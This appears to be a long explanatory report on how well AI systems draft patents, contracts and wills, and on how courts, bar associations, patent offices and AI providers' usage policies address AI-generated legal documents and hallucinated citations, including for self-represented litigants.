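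The researchers set aside 943 cases and used them to test GPT-5, GPT-4o, five open models that anyone can download, and their own system, Patent-MAF. Patent-MAF uses open models that a law firm can run on its own computers, so the details of an unfiled invention don't leave the firm. One model sorts the description into material for the claims and material for the specification, two others write those parts separately, and a final model reconciles them.

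Another model, DeepSeek-V3, compared the drafts with the original patents and scored the drafts out of 100. GPT-5 scored 91.1 for claims and 85.1 for specifications, while Patent-MAF scored 86.7 and 85.4. GPT-4o scored below 74 on both.

A licensed patent attorney also compared pairs of drafts in 60 cases, reading the first main claim and selected passages of the specification. A trainee made the same comparisons to check reliability. The attorney mostly preferred Patent-MAF's drafts to those of the three open models. Patent-MAF and GPT-5 did equally well on consistency between claims and specification, but the attorney preferred GPT-5 more often on completeness, clarity and legal form. DeepSeek-V3's judgments matched the experts' in 82% of comparisons on completeness but only 62% on legal form, so its scores are a weaker guide to whether a draft would hold up legally.

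The errors in Patent-MAF's drafts resemble those in the bicycle lock example. When the sorting model missed a technical feature, the drafting models left it out, and the final model, which checked only for consistency, did not restore it. The claims and the specification sometimes used different names for the same part, and the final model fixed most, but not all, of these mismatches. Models that worked without the figures sometimes misdescribed how the parts fit together. Managing IP's *Testing the limits*, a sponsored article about an experiment with several AI assistants, also reports inconsistent names for the same feature. The assistants correctly identified the invention's technical effects between one-third and two-thirds of the time.

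The attorney ranked AI drafts against each other and used the granted patent as the standard, so the results do not show how many drafts were fit to file. The task was also easier than real work in one respect, because each rewritten description contained all the technical information the model needed. Real inventors leave out details that their lawyers have to ask for. But GPT-5 was already more than a year old in late 2026, and newer models may do better.

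### When attorneys compare drafts blind

Current and former in-house counsel from Google and Meta have described much better results. According to Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents*, they told a conference in October 2026 that AI was rapidly improving at writing patent applications. They also said that experienced attorneys in blind tests often judged AI-drafted patents better than human-drafted ones.

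It is not clear how many drafts these attorneys compared, which tools wrote the AI drafts, whether a lawyer had edited them first, how good the human drafts were, or what the grading criteria were. An attorney asked which of two drafts is better may choose a well-organized one without tracing every claim term and part number, so the chosen draft could still omit a detail that its main claim needs. The tests may also have used better tools than the 2025 Patsnap study did.

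A randomized trial at Google provides firmer evidence, although it measured lawyers working with AI, not AI alone. *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 US firms for three months. Two-thirds, chosen at random, got an unreleased Google drafting tool. All were asked to draft from simulated inventor materials after 10 days and again after 90. Attorneys at an outside firm graded the drafts without knowing who had used AI. They scored enforceability, accuracy, completeness, clarity and "strategic ambiguity", meaning how well a draft leaves useful room for interpretation. The study's AEA RCT Registry entry, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, specified two independent raters per task.

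Access to the tool raised scores by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90. If scores follow a bell curve, the 90-day gain means that the average lawyer with the tool scored higher than about 65% of those without it. Only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed the whole study (Nordqvist, 2026, *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*). Google also had a large stake in the result. It ran the study, paid the direct costs and employed six of the seven authors, and all 11 firms draft patents for it (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*).

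The trial also tested how well the lawyers could review an application without AI. Among those with at least seven years' experience, lawyers who had used the tool for the previous three months did better on average than those who had not. Junior lawyers who had used it did not do better on average, and Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports more high scores and more low scores among them. Lawyers who produce better drafts with AI therefore do not necessarily become better reviewers. Higher average scores for the drafts also do not show how many still contained a fatal defect.

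### Naming the wrong inventor and disclosing too early

A well-written application can still fail because it names the wrong inventor. US law accepts only people as inventors, and an application must name everyone who helped conceive what the claims cover. A wrong name can invalidate a patent, although the USPTO or a court can often correct the error. Correction is harder if the idea came from a model. Suppose a lawyer asks a model for variations on the bicycle lock, and it proposes a light sensor that detects sparks from the saw. If the lawyer adds that version to the claims, there may be no person to name as its inventor.

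The law on patenting inventions made with AI assistance is unsettled. *Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions* (2026) describes an applicant named Perritt, who asked ChatGPT in November 2024 to design a system for finding products that might infringe a patent. He drafted the whole specification with AI assistance and filed it with a declaration describing how he had used AI. The USPTO rejected the application, but an examiner's decision does not bind other applicants or the courts. The paper proposes clarifying the law by filing test applications with different amounts of human contribution.

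An inventor can also lose rights by describing the invention to a chatbot before filing. In Europe, an invention that becomes public before the filing date generally no longer counts as new. The US gives inventors a year to file after they disclose an invention themselves, but Mondaq's *Navigating the risks of AI assisted patent drafting* warns that it is uncertain how this grace period applies to AI platforms. Consumer versions of chatbots often let the provider keep the text, while business versions usually come with a contract that limits how the provider can use it.

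Entering text in a private chat is different from publishing it, and whether it makes the invention public may depend on who can see the text and whether they must keep it confidential. In *AI Does Not Destroy Patent Rights*, Akopyan (2026) accepts that some warnings about lost rights are real but argues that most misidentify the cause, which she says is bad channels and bad judgment rather than AI itself. A lawyer who reviews only the finished draft would not learn which chatbot the inventor had used.

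### Contracts

In the best-known comparison of AI and lawyers on contract drafting, LegalBenchmarks.ai gave 30 drafting tasks from practicing attorneys to 13 AI tools and to in-house commercial lawyers averaging ten years' experience (LawNext, *AI tools match or exceed human lawyers in contract drafting benchmark study*, 2025). It then used automated scoring and expert reviewers to judge whether each draft was reliable, meaning factually accurate and legally adequate.

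The lawyers' drafts were reliable 56.7% of the time, and the AI tools' drafts averaged 57%. The best tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 73.3%, and the best lawyer reached 70%. With 30 tasks, that is a difference of one draft, which could easily be chance. The study covered 450 drafts, or 15 per task, which leaves only about two lawyers' drafts per task after counting one from each of the 13 tools. It is therefore better evidence about the tools than about lawyers in general. It also tested junior- to mid-level work and used models that developers have since replaced.

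The AI tools and the lawyers made different mistakes. In one task, which required a 10% penalty clause, every tool copied the figure correctly, but one lawyer wrote 9%. Another task required the drafter to combine a template, a term sheet and emails, and to take the parties' details from a screenshot. The lawyer's draft had complete details, but every AI draft had incomplete or wrong company information. A contract that names the wrong company may be hard to enforce against the right one.

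In tasks with high legal risk, specialized legal tools gave an explicit warning in 83% of drafts and general-purpose tools in 55%. The lawyers gave none, even for a penalty clause that a New York court might refuse to enforce. These warnings could help, but only if a reviewer reads them and changes the clause. The lawyers took nearly 13 minutes per task and the tools took seconds, so a firm could spend much of the time saved on checking. Of 72 lawyers surveyed who use AI for legal work, only 6% required complete accuracy before using a tool, and 55% were comfortable with accuracy below 90%.

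Court disputes over clauses drafted by AI are hard to find, and Janzen, in *When AI Becomes a Drafter of Contracts*, had not yet seen a court interpret one. He notes that courts usually enforce clear wording as written and read ambiguous wording against the party that drafted it. An AI tool cannot testify about what a clause was intended to mean, so a court might treat the person who wrote the prompt as the drafter.

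A Delaware decision of March 2026 involved faulty advice from ChatGPT about a contract, not a clause drafted by AI. Alston & Bird's *Your AI chats may be used against you* explains that the South Korean game publisher Krafton had bought a studio for $500 million and agreed to pay up to $250 million more if the studio met revenue targets. The contract left the studio's leaders in control unless Krafton had cause to fire them. The court found that Krafton's chief executive had followed ChatGPT's guidance in breaching the contract.

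AI-drafted contracts may contain errors that never lead to a reported case, so the scarcity of cases does not show that these contracts are sound. A faulty clause does no harm unless the event it covers, such as a late delivery or the sale of a company, happens. Even then, the parties may renegotiate, settle or go to private arbitration without leaving a public record. If the dispute reaches court, the judge will have to decide what the words mean and may have no reason to ask whether a model wrote them. Unlike an invented case in a brief, which strongly suggests AI use, a missing exception or a wrong date looks like a mistake any lawyer could have made.

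### Wills

An error in a will can stay hidden even longer, because it usually matters only after the person who made the will has died and can no longer explain or correct it. The sources on AI-drafted wills contain legal analysis but no counts of failures.

Cole Schotz's *The Risks of Using Artificial Intelligence to Draft Wills and Testamentary Devices* describes several ways a will drafted by AI could fail in New York. The witnesses must all sign at the end of the will within a single 30-day period. A model can give correct instructions for the signing, but it cannot supervise it. Courts also disregard almost anything after the signature of the person making the will. If a model placed a gift of the family home below that signature, the gift would have no effect, even if everyone agreed that the person had wanted it.

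Peters (2026), in *Generated Wills and Responsible AI Use in Estate Law*, proposes that wills written entirely with AI disclose that fact and include the prompt and a signed list of the risks. The prompt could help show what the person asked for. But in New York, a court can use evidence of what someone intended to interpret ambiguous wording, not to excuse a failure to follow the signing rules.

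## What courts, bar associations and patent offices require

Under Peters's proposal for AI-written wills, readers would know that a model had drafted the will, but no one would have to check it. Some courts have adopted similar disclosure rules. Others require a certification or rely on a general duty to verify. Florida and California made opposite choices about disclosure in 2026.

### Duty, certification and disclosure

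Under a general duty to verify, the person responsible for a document must check it but does not have to file proof of the check. California's SB 574, signed on September 30, 2026, contains such a duty. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), a court paper may not contain any citation that a responsible attorney "has not personally verified". A breach is usually discovered only when somebody finds a bad citation.

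A certification is a statement the filer makes to the court, either in a separate document or by signing the filing. The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026) amended the state's signature rule so that each signer represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Signing under Rule 11 also makes a statement to the court, but one that does not mention individual citations.

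A disclosure rule requires filers to report that they used AI, whether or not anyone checked the result. SB 574 also requires a lawyer who uses generative AI to "disclose the use of generative artificial intelligence to the court". A lawyer could comply and still file invented cases, although the judge and the opponent would know to look for them.

In *Mata*, Peter LoDuca had already vouched for his filing, so another duty or certification might not have changed what he did. But to disclose AI use accurately, he would have had to ask Steven Schwartz how he found the cases.

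### How much review a task needs

The American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary national body, writes model ethics rules that states adapt for their own lawyers. Its Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024 applies those rules to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, but it addresses how much checking is enough, which Rule 11 leaves open.

Under the ABA's opinion, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who uses AI to generate ideas may need to check less than one who uses it to state the law. A lawyer who has a tool summarize many contracts may not have to read them all if the lawyer first checked its summaries of a smaller batch against the contracts and found them accurate. Good experience with a tool built for legal work can also justify less review. The opinion makes no such allowance for court filings. Before submitting one, the lawyer has to review the AI's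 analysis and citations and correct any errors, including misstatements of law and failures to cite controlling decisions.

A test batch with no errors does not rule out a significant error rate. If a tool gets one summary in 20 wrong, and the errors are independent, a lawyer who checks 30 summaries has about a 21% chance of finding no errors (0.95^30 ≈ 0.21). That risk may be acceptable for a first sort of low-value contracts, but not for the list of promises a buyer relies on when purchasing a company.

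An article in the National Law Review objects to letting lawyers rely on their past experience with a tool, as the ABA's opinion does. Providers keep changing their models, so a tool that was reliable last week may not be reliable today. The article considers the allowance inconsistent with the opinion's own description of these tools as "a rapidly moving target". Lawyers could retest a tool after each update, but they may not know when the provider has changed the model.

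California's bar has also had to decide how much review to require. The first draft of its comment on the competence rule, quoted in the ABA Journal's *California bar proposes first AI-specific changes to ethics rules*, said that a lawyer "must independently review, verify and exercise professional judgment regarding any output" used for a client. Taken literally, this wording covers even a list of ideas or a summary of an email. After public comments, the bar's ethics committee approved a narrower version in June 2026. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would require lawyers to exercise professional judgment about every aspect of using AI, but to verify only cited authorities.

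### The patent office's signature rule

In February 2024, the USPTO's director, Katherine Vidal, wrote to the office's two tribunals about invented citations. Vidal (2024) concluded in *The Applicability of Existing Regulations as to Party and Practitioner Misconduct* that the existing rules were adequate. The main one is 37 CFR 11.18, which the office modeled on Rule 11 and which requires the same reasonable inquiry. Vidal wrote, "Simply assuming the accuracy of an AI tool is not a reasonable inquiry". She added that the inquiry can include finding out how the paper was prepared and whether that process may have introduced errors or omissions.

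Two months later, a notice from the USPTO (2024) applied this reasoning to everyone who deals with the office. The notice does not have the force of law, but the rules it interprets do. A person must sign each paper and may not have an AI tool apply the signature. If the paper contains false facts or authorities, the office can strike it, end the proceedings or refer the practitioner for discipline.

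Several of the notice's instructions address defects that AI-drafted patent applications tend to have. Before filing, practitioners should take extra care to verify that an AI-drafted specification is technically accurate and supports the claims, because new matter cannot be added later. Applicants may include prophetic examples, which describe experiments that nobody has carried out, but a reader must be able to distinguish them from real results. Practitioners should also reconsider who the inventors are if a model has added versions of the invention that the inventors never thought of.

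The duty also covers the lists of earlier patents and publications that applicants send to examiners. A model can produce a very long list in seconds, and an examiner then has to work through it. Under the notice, the person who signs the list is therefore expected to review every document on it and remove the clearly irrelevant ones.

The USPTO does not generally require applicants to disclose that they used AI to draft a paper, unless it asks. But they must disclose any use that is material to whether the invention can be patented. For example, if a lawyer knows that a model, not a named inventor, came up with what a claim covers, the lawyer must tell the office. This duty is narrower than California's because it covers only AI use that could affect the decision.

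These instructions cover what practitioners should check, but not how to find a gap such as the undefined term "cutting signature" in the bicycle lock application.

### Certificates and declarations in court

Courts began requiring statements about AI use within weeks of the revelations in *Mata*. In May 2023 Judge Brantley Starr, of the federal trial court in northern Texas, ordered lawyers and self-represented litigants to file a certificate when they first appeared in a case. They had to attest either that no generative AI would draft any part of their filings, or that a person would check any AI-drafted text against printed reporters or traditional legal databases.

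Starr's certificate required people to check AI-drafted text and specified how, which ruled out asking the chatbot, as Schwartz had done. Its weakness was that people filed it once, at the start, so a lawyer might sign it months before writing a brief that cited a fake case. By April 2024 several other federal and state judges had issued orders requiring certifications, according to the USPTO.

The Fifth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, then proposed requiring a certification for each filing. Filers would have certified either that they had not used generative AI in drafting or that all AI-generated text had been "reviewed for accuracy and approved by a human" (Strench, 2023). The court could have struck the document or imposed sanctions for a false statement. The proposal demanded less than Starr's order because it did not specify who should review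 the text or what the review should involve. After receiving comments, the court announced in June 2024 that it would not adopt a special rule at that time.

In a December 2023 notice, updated in May 2024, Canada's Federal Court told parties to declare in the first paragraph of a document if they had used AI to generate content in it. The requirement also applies to people without lawyers, but not when someone uses AI only to suggest or criticize wording and then makes the changes personally. The court said it would not hold a declaration, by itself, against the party who made it. Parties still have to check the content, but the declaration does not cover this check.

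### The rule changes of 2026

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, Rule 2.515 | Everyone who signs a filing | Represent that authorities exist and are accurately cited | In force since June 15, 2026 |
| New York, Part 161 | Lawyers and parties who use AI | Understand the tool's limits and cite no fictitious authority | Adopted by June 2026 |
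| Texas, Rule 13 | Everyone who signs a filing | Represent that they verified the filing | Proposed in June 2026 |
| California, SB 574 | Lawyers | Verify citations and disclose AI use | Signed; due to take effect January 1, 2027 |
| California, ethics rules | Lawyers | Verify authorities as part of the duty of candor | Proposed; the state supreme court must approve them |
| California, Rule 10.430 | Courts that permit generative AI | Adopt a policy on its use | In force since September 2025 |

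#### Florida

Florida's supreme court acted because several of the state's judicial circuits had written their own AI rules. The accompanying administrative order calls the result a "patchwork" and bars local courts from requiring filers to disclose AI use or certify accuracy. Judges may still warn people about AI and sanctions. The court had not published the amendment for comment beforehand, so it accepted comments until August 11, while the rule was already in force. *A Positive Step?* (2026) points out that the decision does not change the separate rules that regulate Florida's lawyers.

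The new sentence is stricter than the ones around it. Florida signers also represent that there are good grounds for the document, but only "to the best of" their knowledge and belief, while the statement about authorities has no such qualification. A signer who honestly believes a fabricated case is real still makes a false representation, although the court must hear the signer before deciding whether to impose a sanction.

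It is less clear whether a real case with an invented holding counts as "accurately cited". A lawyer could argue that a citation is accurate if the name, volume and page are right. The answer could affect many cases, since *Commit or Abstain?* reports that 933 of the 2,203 matters then in Charlotin's database, or about 42%, involved a real authority that did not support the point it was cited for.

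#### Texas and New York

The Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026) would have signers represent that they have verified the filing, including that its "legal citations, quotations, and holdings are not fabricated". The version for appeals adds citations to the record, the documents and testimony from the trial. An official comment excludes disagreements over how to interpret a real case. This exclusion may be hard to apply, because a lawyer who has misstated a holding can call the mistake an interpretation.

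The Texas proposal would also let courts penalize a groundless filing on that basis alone. Under the old wording, the signer must also have acted in bad faith or meant to harass someone; the new wording treats these as separate faults. However, judges would have to keep any sanction proportionate and try lesser ones before striking a filing, dismissing a case or holding someone in contempt, or else explain why lesser ones would not work. The court took comments until September 1 and expected the changes to start on October 1, but *Commit or Abstain?*, a paper from October 2026, still describes them as a proposal.

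New York wrote its rule, Part 161, specifically for AI users. According to the NY Daily Record (2026), it requires lawyers and parties who plan to use AI to understand its capabilities and limitations. The rule goes further than Florida's in one respect, because a person could breach it without citing anything false.

#### California's statute

California's SB 574 began in 2025 as a bill about housing approvals and gained its AI provisions in January 2026. ComplexDiscovery's *California lawmakers have days to decide whether to put personal citation verification* describes how the legislature then revised it. The early version required lawyers to have "personally read and verified" each citation, and the final one dropped "read". Lawmakers also removed a clause that would have made judges disclose whether anyone had relied on AI in researching or drafting a ruling. Instead, they told the Judicial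 Council, which sets policy for the state's courts, to revisit its standard on judges' use of AI. The statute will therefore require lawyers to disclose their use of AI to judges without requiring judges to disclose theirs to lawyers.

California's citation rule applies to every citation, whether or not AI supplied it. Lawmakers put the rule in the state's equivalent of federal Rule 11, so that section's limits apply. The section does not cover discovery, the stage at which the parties exchange evidence. It also gives a lawyer 21 days to withdraw or correct a challenged paper, even when the judge raises the problem. Federal Rule 11 gives no such period when the judge raises it. Under the California section, a lawyer could therefore cite a fake case, wait to be caught and then withdraw the paper without penalty. Courts may have other powers to punish the conduct.

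The legislature also seems to have accidentally changed which fines clients are protected from. The old law barred fines against a client for breaches of "paragraph (2)", which required legal arguments to have a basis in law. The new citation rule is now paragraph (2), but the protection in the final text still refers to that number. Read literally, it protects clients from fines over unverified citations but no longer from fines over their lawyers' baseless arguments.

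Other parts of the law are so brief that their meaning is open to dispute. The statute forbids lawyers to "delegate the practice of law" to generative AI but does not define the practice of law. Erin Fraser, a trusts and estates lawyer, argued in an essay described by ComplexDiscovery that the ban could cover research, drafting and messages to clients. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) describes a narrower ban, on "fully" handing over core legal work, but the word "fully" is not in the statute.

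The disclosure clause does not specify what form the disclosure should take or where it should appear. The California Courts Newsroom's *Use AI?* (2026) describes the clause as applying when lawyers use AI to produce documents for the court. A cautious lawyer who used AI only to find cases or summarize testimony might read "all documents" to include that work and disclose it too. It is also unclear whether a California lawyer would have to make the disclosure to a federal court.

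#### Ethics rules, court staff and England

The State Bar of California's proposals overlap with the statute. Under one proposed comment, the duty of candor to a court would include checking that no authority is "fabricated, misstated, or taken out of context", which clearly covers misrepresented cases. Another would require managing lawyers to set internal policies on AI. The second round of public comment closed on August 6, and *Commit or Abstain?* still describes the candor change as proposed. The bar's updated practical guidance, which its trustees approved in May, is more detailed but is not a rule. It tells lawyers not to let AI agents make substantive legal determinations or file papers without meaningful supervision.

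California's Rule 10.430 applies to the courts themselves and required any court that permits generative AI to adopt a policy by December 15, 2025. *Commit or Abstain?* notes that these policies must address hallucinated output. A judge's order can also contain a fabricated citation, which later filings may repeat on the judge's authority.

In England, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil court procedure, set up a working group in 2025 to consider whether lawyers need rules for using AI to prepare court documents. These documents include witness statements, for which checking citations is little help because a model can change the evidence by rewording a witness's account, without inventing a source.

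### Do courts need special rules for AI?

Lawyers who oppose special rules argue that citing a fake case breaches existing law however the case got into the brief. An article in The Texas Lawbook called the Fifth Circuit's proposal "largely redundant of existing rules" and warned that it could lead to "satellite litigation", or disputes about the filing instead of the case. Later Fifth Circuit decisions give the critics some support. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), which the UNC Law Library cites, the court disciplined a lawyer over hallucinated cases without having adopted the rule. In *Guerra Quezada v. United States* (August 2026), it did not mention AI but rejected arguments partly because the case citations were "systematically defective".

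Disputes over how someone wrote a document could be costly. Word processors now include generative features, so a lawyer who accepts a suggested sentence may not know whether they can certify that they used no AI. An opponent who suspects a false certification might demand the lawyer's prompts. Some lawyers might avoid AI altogether, even for work that it improves, such as the patent drafts in Google's trial. And if nearly every filing carries a disclosure, judges can't use disclosures to decide which filings to check.

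Careful wording can reduce some of these drawbacks. Canada exempts AI suggestions, so lawyers do not have to declare spelling and style tools. It also assures parties that a declaration will not count against them, which gives lawyers less reason to hide their use of AI. The Fifth Circuit's certificate would have allowed any amount of AI drafting as long as a person reviewed the result. But disclosures lose their value as AI use becomes universal, however the rules are worded.

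Supporters' best argument is that some people do not know the risk, and a certificate like Starr's warns them before they file a brief. Schwartz did not know that ChatGPT could invent a case, and he would not have learned it from Rule 11. People without lawyers, who account for most of the US cases that the UNC Law Library counted, may know neither the rule nor the risk.

Critics can answer that a court can warn filers without requiring a certificate. Florida's order leaves judges free to educate filers, and a court could post a warning on its filing page. People also sign forms without thinking, as LoDuca did. Still, a form that makes filers choose between "no AI" and "AI, checked in a database" is harder to overlook than a notice, and inexperienced filers can learn from it where to check.

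That argument supports some of the new rules much better than others. SB 574's citation and disclosure duties bind only lawyers, so self-represented litigants, the larger group, get no warning from them. New York's and Florida's rules bind everyone, but a self-represented litigant who has never heard of them gets no warning either unless the court points them out.

Some supporters want clearer duties more than warnings. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Comment to the California State Bar on AI-related proposed ethics rule changes*, described a "growing epidemic" of lawyers' AI-tainted filings and noted that the proposed rules would make the duty to verify authorities explicit. The objection that such rules are redundant is weakest when they spell out this duty. Under Florida's sentence, a lawyer cannot argue, as one might under Rule 11, that a spot check was enough, and a violation does not require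 bad faith. Because the sentence does not mention AI, the parties also have no reason to dispute which tool produced the citation.

Under this strict standard, even a lawyer who opened every source but was misled by a database error would have made a false representation, and would depend on the judge's discretion to avoid a sanction. ComplexDiscovery reports a law firm's warning that California's version does not let the signing lawyer delegate verification to junior staff, which could raise the price of legal services.

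## Disclaimers in AI tools and users who have no lawyer

The new court rules bind the people who file documents. Companies that make language models also set rules, which users accept by contract, and these often call for a professional's involvement when the model is used for legal advice. People who turned to a chatbot because they had no lawyer usually cannot meet this condition.

### What the terms ask for

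OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid "building or offering AI tools" that give other people tailored advice requiring a license, unless a licensed professional has "appropriate involvement". The policy does not define that term. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* quotes a broader clause from October 2025, which barred the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license". ChatGPT still answered legal questions under that clause. FindLaw explained at the time that the models would continue to provide what users asked for, perhaps with a disclaimer.

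The current policy also prohibits automating high-stakes legal actions, including submissions, "without human review", but it does not require the reviewer to be a lawyer. A self-represented litigant who reads a motion before an AI agent files it would seem to comply, even if they cannot recognize an invented case.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more specific. The current version, which ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy* dates to November 12, 2026, covers advising individuals on their legal rights or a specific legal matter, and preparing documents for them to sign or file. Before the individual receives the advice, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" it and have the authority to change it. The reviewer needs a license if the law requires one for that work, and remains responsible for the result. The individual must also be told that AI produced the advice. An earlier version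 of Anthropic's rules placed similar duties on businesses that advised consumers.

These requirements do not apply to general information about the law or to research and drafting that never reaches the client as advice. A lawyer could therefore use Claude, Anthropic's model, for an internal memo without telling the client, but would have to tell the client if Claude had drafted the client's will.

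Individual ChatGPT users also accept OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which forbid them to rely on the output "as a substitute for professional advice" and require them to evaluate its accuracy, "including using human review as appropriate". Another clause prohibits using output about a person for any purpose that could have a legal impact on that person. Its examples include decisions about credit, jobs and housing, so it seems aimed at lenders, employers and landlords. Read literally, it could also stop a tenant from using in court ChatGPT's summary of a landlord's conduct.

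| Who uses the model | OpenAI's requirement | Anthropic's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| A company selling a chatbot that advises tenants | Appropriate involvement by a licensed professional | Review by a qualified person before the tenant gets the advice, and disclosure of AI use |
| A lawyer drafting a will for a client | Evaluation of the output | The lawyer's own review, and disclosure to the client |
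| A relative writing someone's court papers | Evaluation of the output; the ban on offering tools probably does not apply | Review by a qualified person, and disclosure |
| A person working on their own case | Evaluation of the output | Unclear |

The last case is unclear because Anthropic's policy assumes that one person uses the model and another receives the advice. People who ask Claude about their own legal matters are both the user and the recipient. No one can review the answer before they see it, because it appears on their screen as the model writes it.

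### Warnings, contracts and product design

A notice under a chatbot's answer telling users to consult a lawyer appears at a useful moment, but they can ignore it. A contractual duty can shift responsibility to people who have never read the contract. Neither measure stops a bad draft from reaching a court. To stop one, the product would have to refuse to write the document or hold it until a qualified person approved it.

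The two companies rely mainly on contract terms to govern legal uses of their models. Anthropic also uses automatic safeguards that can block some outputs, and it offers adjusted safeguards to approved users in certain fields, but the examples it gives are cybersecurity and the life sciences. Both companies monitor for violations and can suspend accounts. Neither policy describes a step to confirm that a reviewer exists or holds a license. A business that sold unreviewed legal advice could lose access to the model, but that would not help a customer who had already missed a deadline.

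The contract also determines who pays when the advice is wrong. Under OpenAI's terms, individuals use the output at their "sole risk", and the company's total liability is limited to $100 or the amount the user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Someone who lost a case because of bad advice could recover at most $100 if they used the free version, or $240 if they had paid $20 a month, unless the law where they live overrides the limit. *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026) reports that a federal court in Michigan fined one self-represented litigant $2,900 over AI hallucinations. Users who do not opt out within 30 days must take most disputes to private arbitration and cannot join a class action, though they can still use small claims court.

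Limits like these are easier to defend for a general-purpose chatbot, because users can ask it about anything and a company that charges nothing for it could not insure every lawsuit they might bring. Brenda Leong, a lawyer quoted by Bloomberg Government, argues that people bear some responsibility for understanding that a machine is not their lawyer. That is fair to expect of Steven Schwartz, who had practiced for thirty years when he relied on ChatGPT in *Mata*, but harder to expect of people who do not know what a lawyer would have checked.

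### Why a duty to review helps so little

*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) cites figures showing that 27% of federal civil cases from 2000 to 2019 had at least one self-represented litigant. In state courts, the share was about three-quarters of roughly 20 million civil cases a year. Many of these litigants now use AI. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) reports that two recent studies flagged AI writing in more than 18% of these litigants' filings, though human writing can also trigger such flags.

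In the UNC Law Library's count, about 60% of US cases of improper AI use involved people representing themselves. Because self-represented people appear in so many court cases overall, that share does not show that they misuse AI more often than lawyers do per document filed.

People without lawyers have more trouble finding the errors. Liu and colleagues, citing decisions from Colorado and Washington State, note that these litigants lack access to commercial legal databases and often do not know that AI can invent cases. A clear warning could make them aware of invented cases, but they would still have trouble checking citations without those databases. A litigant who heeds the warning and searches CourtListener may find no match even for a real case if the citation uses Westlaw's or Lexis's own numbering.

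A litigant who finds a decision cited in an AI draft must still work out whether it supports the argument, and may have asked a chatbot because they couldn't do that themselves. They could pay a lawyer to check only the finished draft, but a careful reviewer has to learn the facts, read the cases and consider what the draft left out, so checking may cost nearly as much as writing. For someone who could not afford to have a lawyer write the document, a disclaimer calling for professional review mainly determines who is to blame for errors.

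As Pierga points out, the American Bar Association's guidance on AI does not apply to self-represented people. Courts read their filings generously but still expect them to follow the same procedural rules as lawyers. In January 2026 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined to sanction a self-represented litigant over suspected AI errors but reminded others that "Accuracy and honesty matter."

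### What legal tests leave out

The usual tests of legal AI could mislead about how well it serves people who have no lawyer. Lou and Shin argue that only a lawyer could have prepared the test questions, which include only the relevant facts and make the legal issue clear. High scores therefore show what a model can do when the question is well prepared. People without legal training may bury the important fact in a long story, leave it out or start from a mistaken idea of the law.

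Omitting a fact can be worse than presenting it badly. In Taranukhin and Shwartz's appeal-deadline example, the user mentioned that the opponent was a federal agency, but many people would have asked only how long they had to appeal. A model could then give the ordinary 30-day answer without making any mistake about the facts it had. A user who didn't know the exception would have no reason to mention the agency or correct the answer.

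A good lawyer would have asked who the opponent was. Models can ask questions too, but Lou and Shin cite research by Kirichenko and colleagues in which training models to reason made them 24% worse, on average, at declining to answer when they should. Lou and Shin infer that models' progress on legal tests may help lawyers more than people without lawyers, widening the gap between them. That is possible, but newer models might also get better at asking follow-up questions, which a test with a single prompt and a single answer would not detect.

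Their own experiment is a modest illustration. They gave three small OpenAI models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini) 100 multiple-choice questions in English from LEXam, a benchmark based on law school exams. One version of the questions had a typo in every second, third or fourth word. Another had 10 or 30 sentences of scenic description on each side of the question. A third had two such sentences between each sentence of the question and between the answer choices.

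Accuracy generally fell, and the models' ranking changed with the type of distortion. More typos did not always make a model less accurate. The researchers chose scenery as the irrelevant detail because it should be easy to ignore, and they expect a litigant's irrelevant but legal-sounding details to cause more trouble. Few people make a typo in every other word, however, and a sample of 100 questions is too small to measure modest differences well. The models were also small and, by late 2026, old. The experiment supports testing legal AI on realistic questions from lay people, but it does not show how badly current models would perform on them.

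Lou and Shin expect people to trust a wrong answer more when it agrees with a theory they already hold. A person who asks a chatbot to confirm that a landlord acted illegally may get a confidently worded argument with realistic citations, and a general warning at the bottom of the page does not identify the errors in it.

### When the alternative is no help

The best argument for letting people use these tools is that many would otherwise face a court without help. A bankruptcy court in North Carolina recognized in *In re Bryant* (2025), which Liu and colleagues cite, that self-represented litigants stand to gain the most from AI's ability to widen access to justice. In many cases, an AI draft should therefore be compared with what the person would have written alone, or with filing nothing, rather than with a lawyer's draft.

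Legal documents that people write without help are often weak. Lou and Shin describe an experiment by Toy-Cronin and colleagues in which lay people and lawyers drafted claims from the same facts for a mock online court. The lay drafters were worse at reporting the details that mattered and sometimes presented them confusingly. Retired judges, who did not know who had written each claim, rated the lay claims lower overall, with exceptions in both directions. A model that turns a muddled account into a clear one would address this weakness.

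Pierga quotes Jonah Perlin, a Georgetown law professor who saw similar problems as a court clerk. Perlin thinks AI can help people make arguments the way courts require, much as books of legal forms have long done, and that on balance it gives people access they would not otherwise have. But he cautions that AI can produce something that "looks convincing, even if it is factually wrong."

The risk of using an AI draft without a lawyer's review depends on the document. A tenant who does not respond to an eviction suit can lose by default. A response that admits or denies each of the landlord's claims and sets out the rent payments may not need to cite any cases, so the model would have no citations to invent. The remaining errors would mostly concern dates, payments and conversations, which the tenant can check better than a lawyer could. Even a simple response can go wrong, though, if the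 model misstates the deadline or omits a defense. An appeal brief is much riskier because it depends on legal authorities that the writer may be unable to evaluate.

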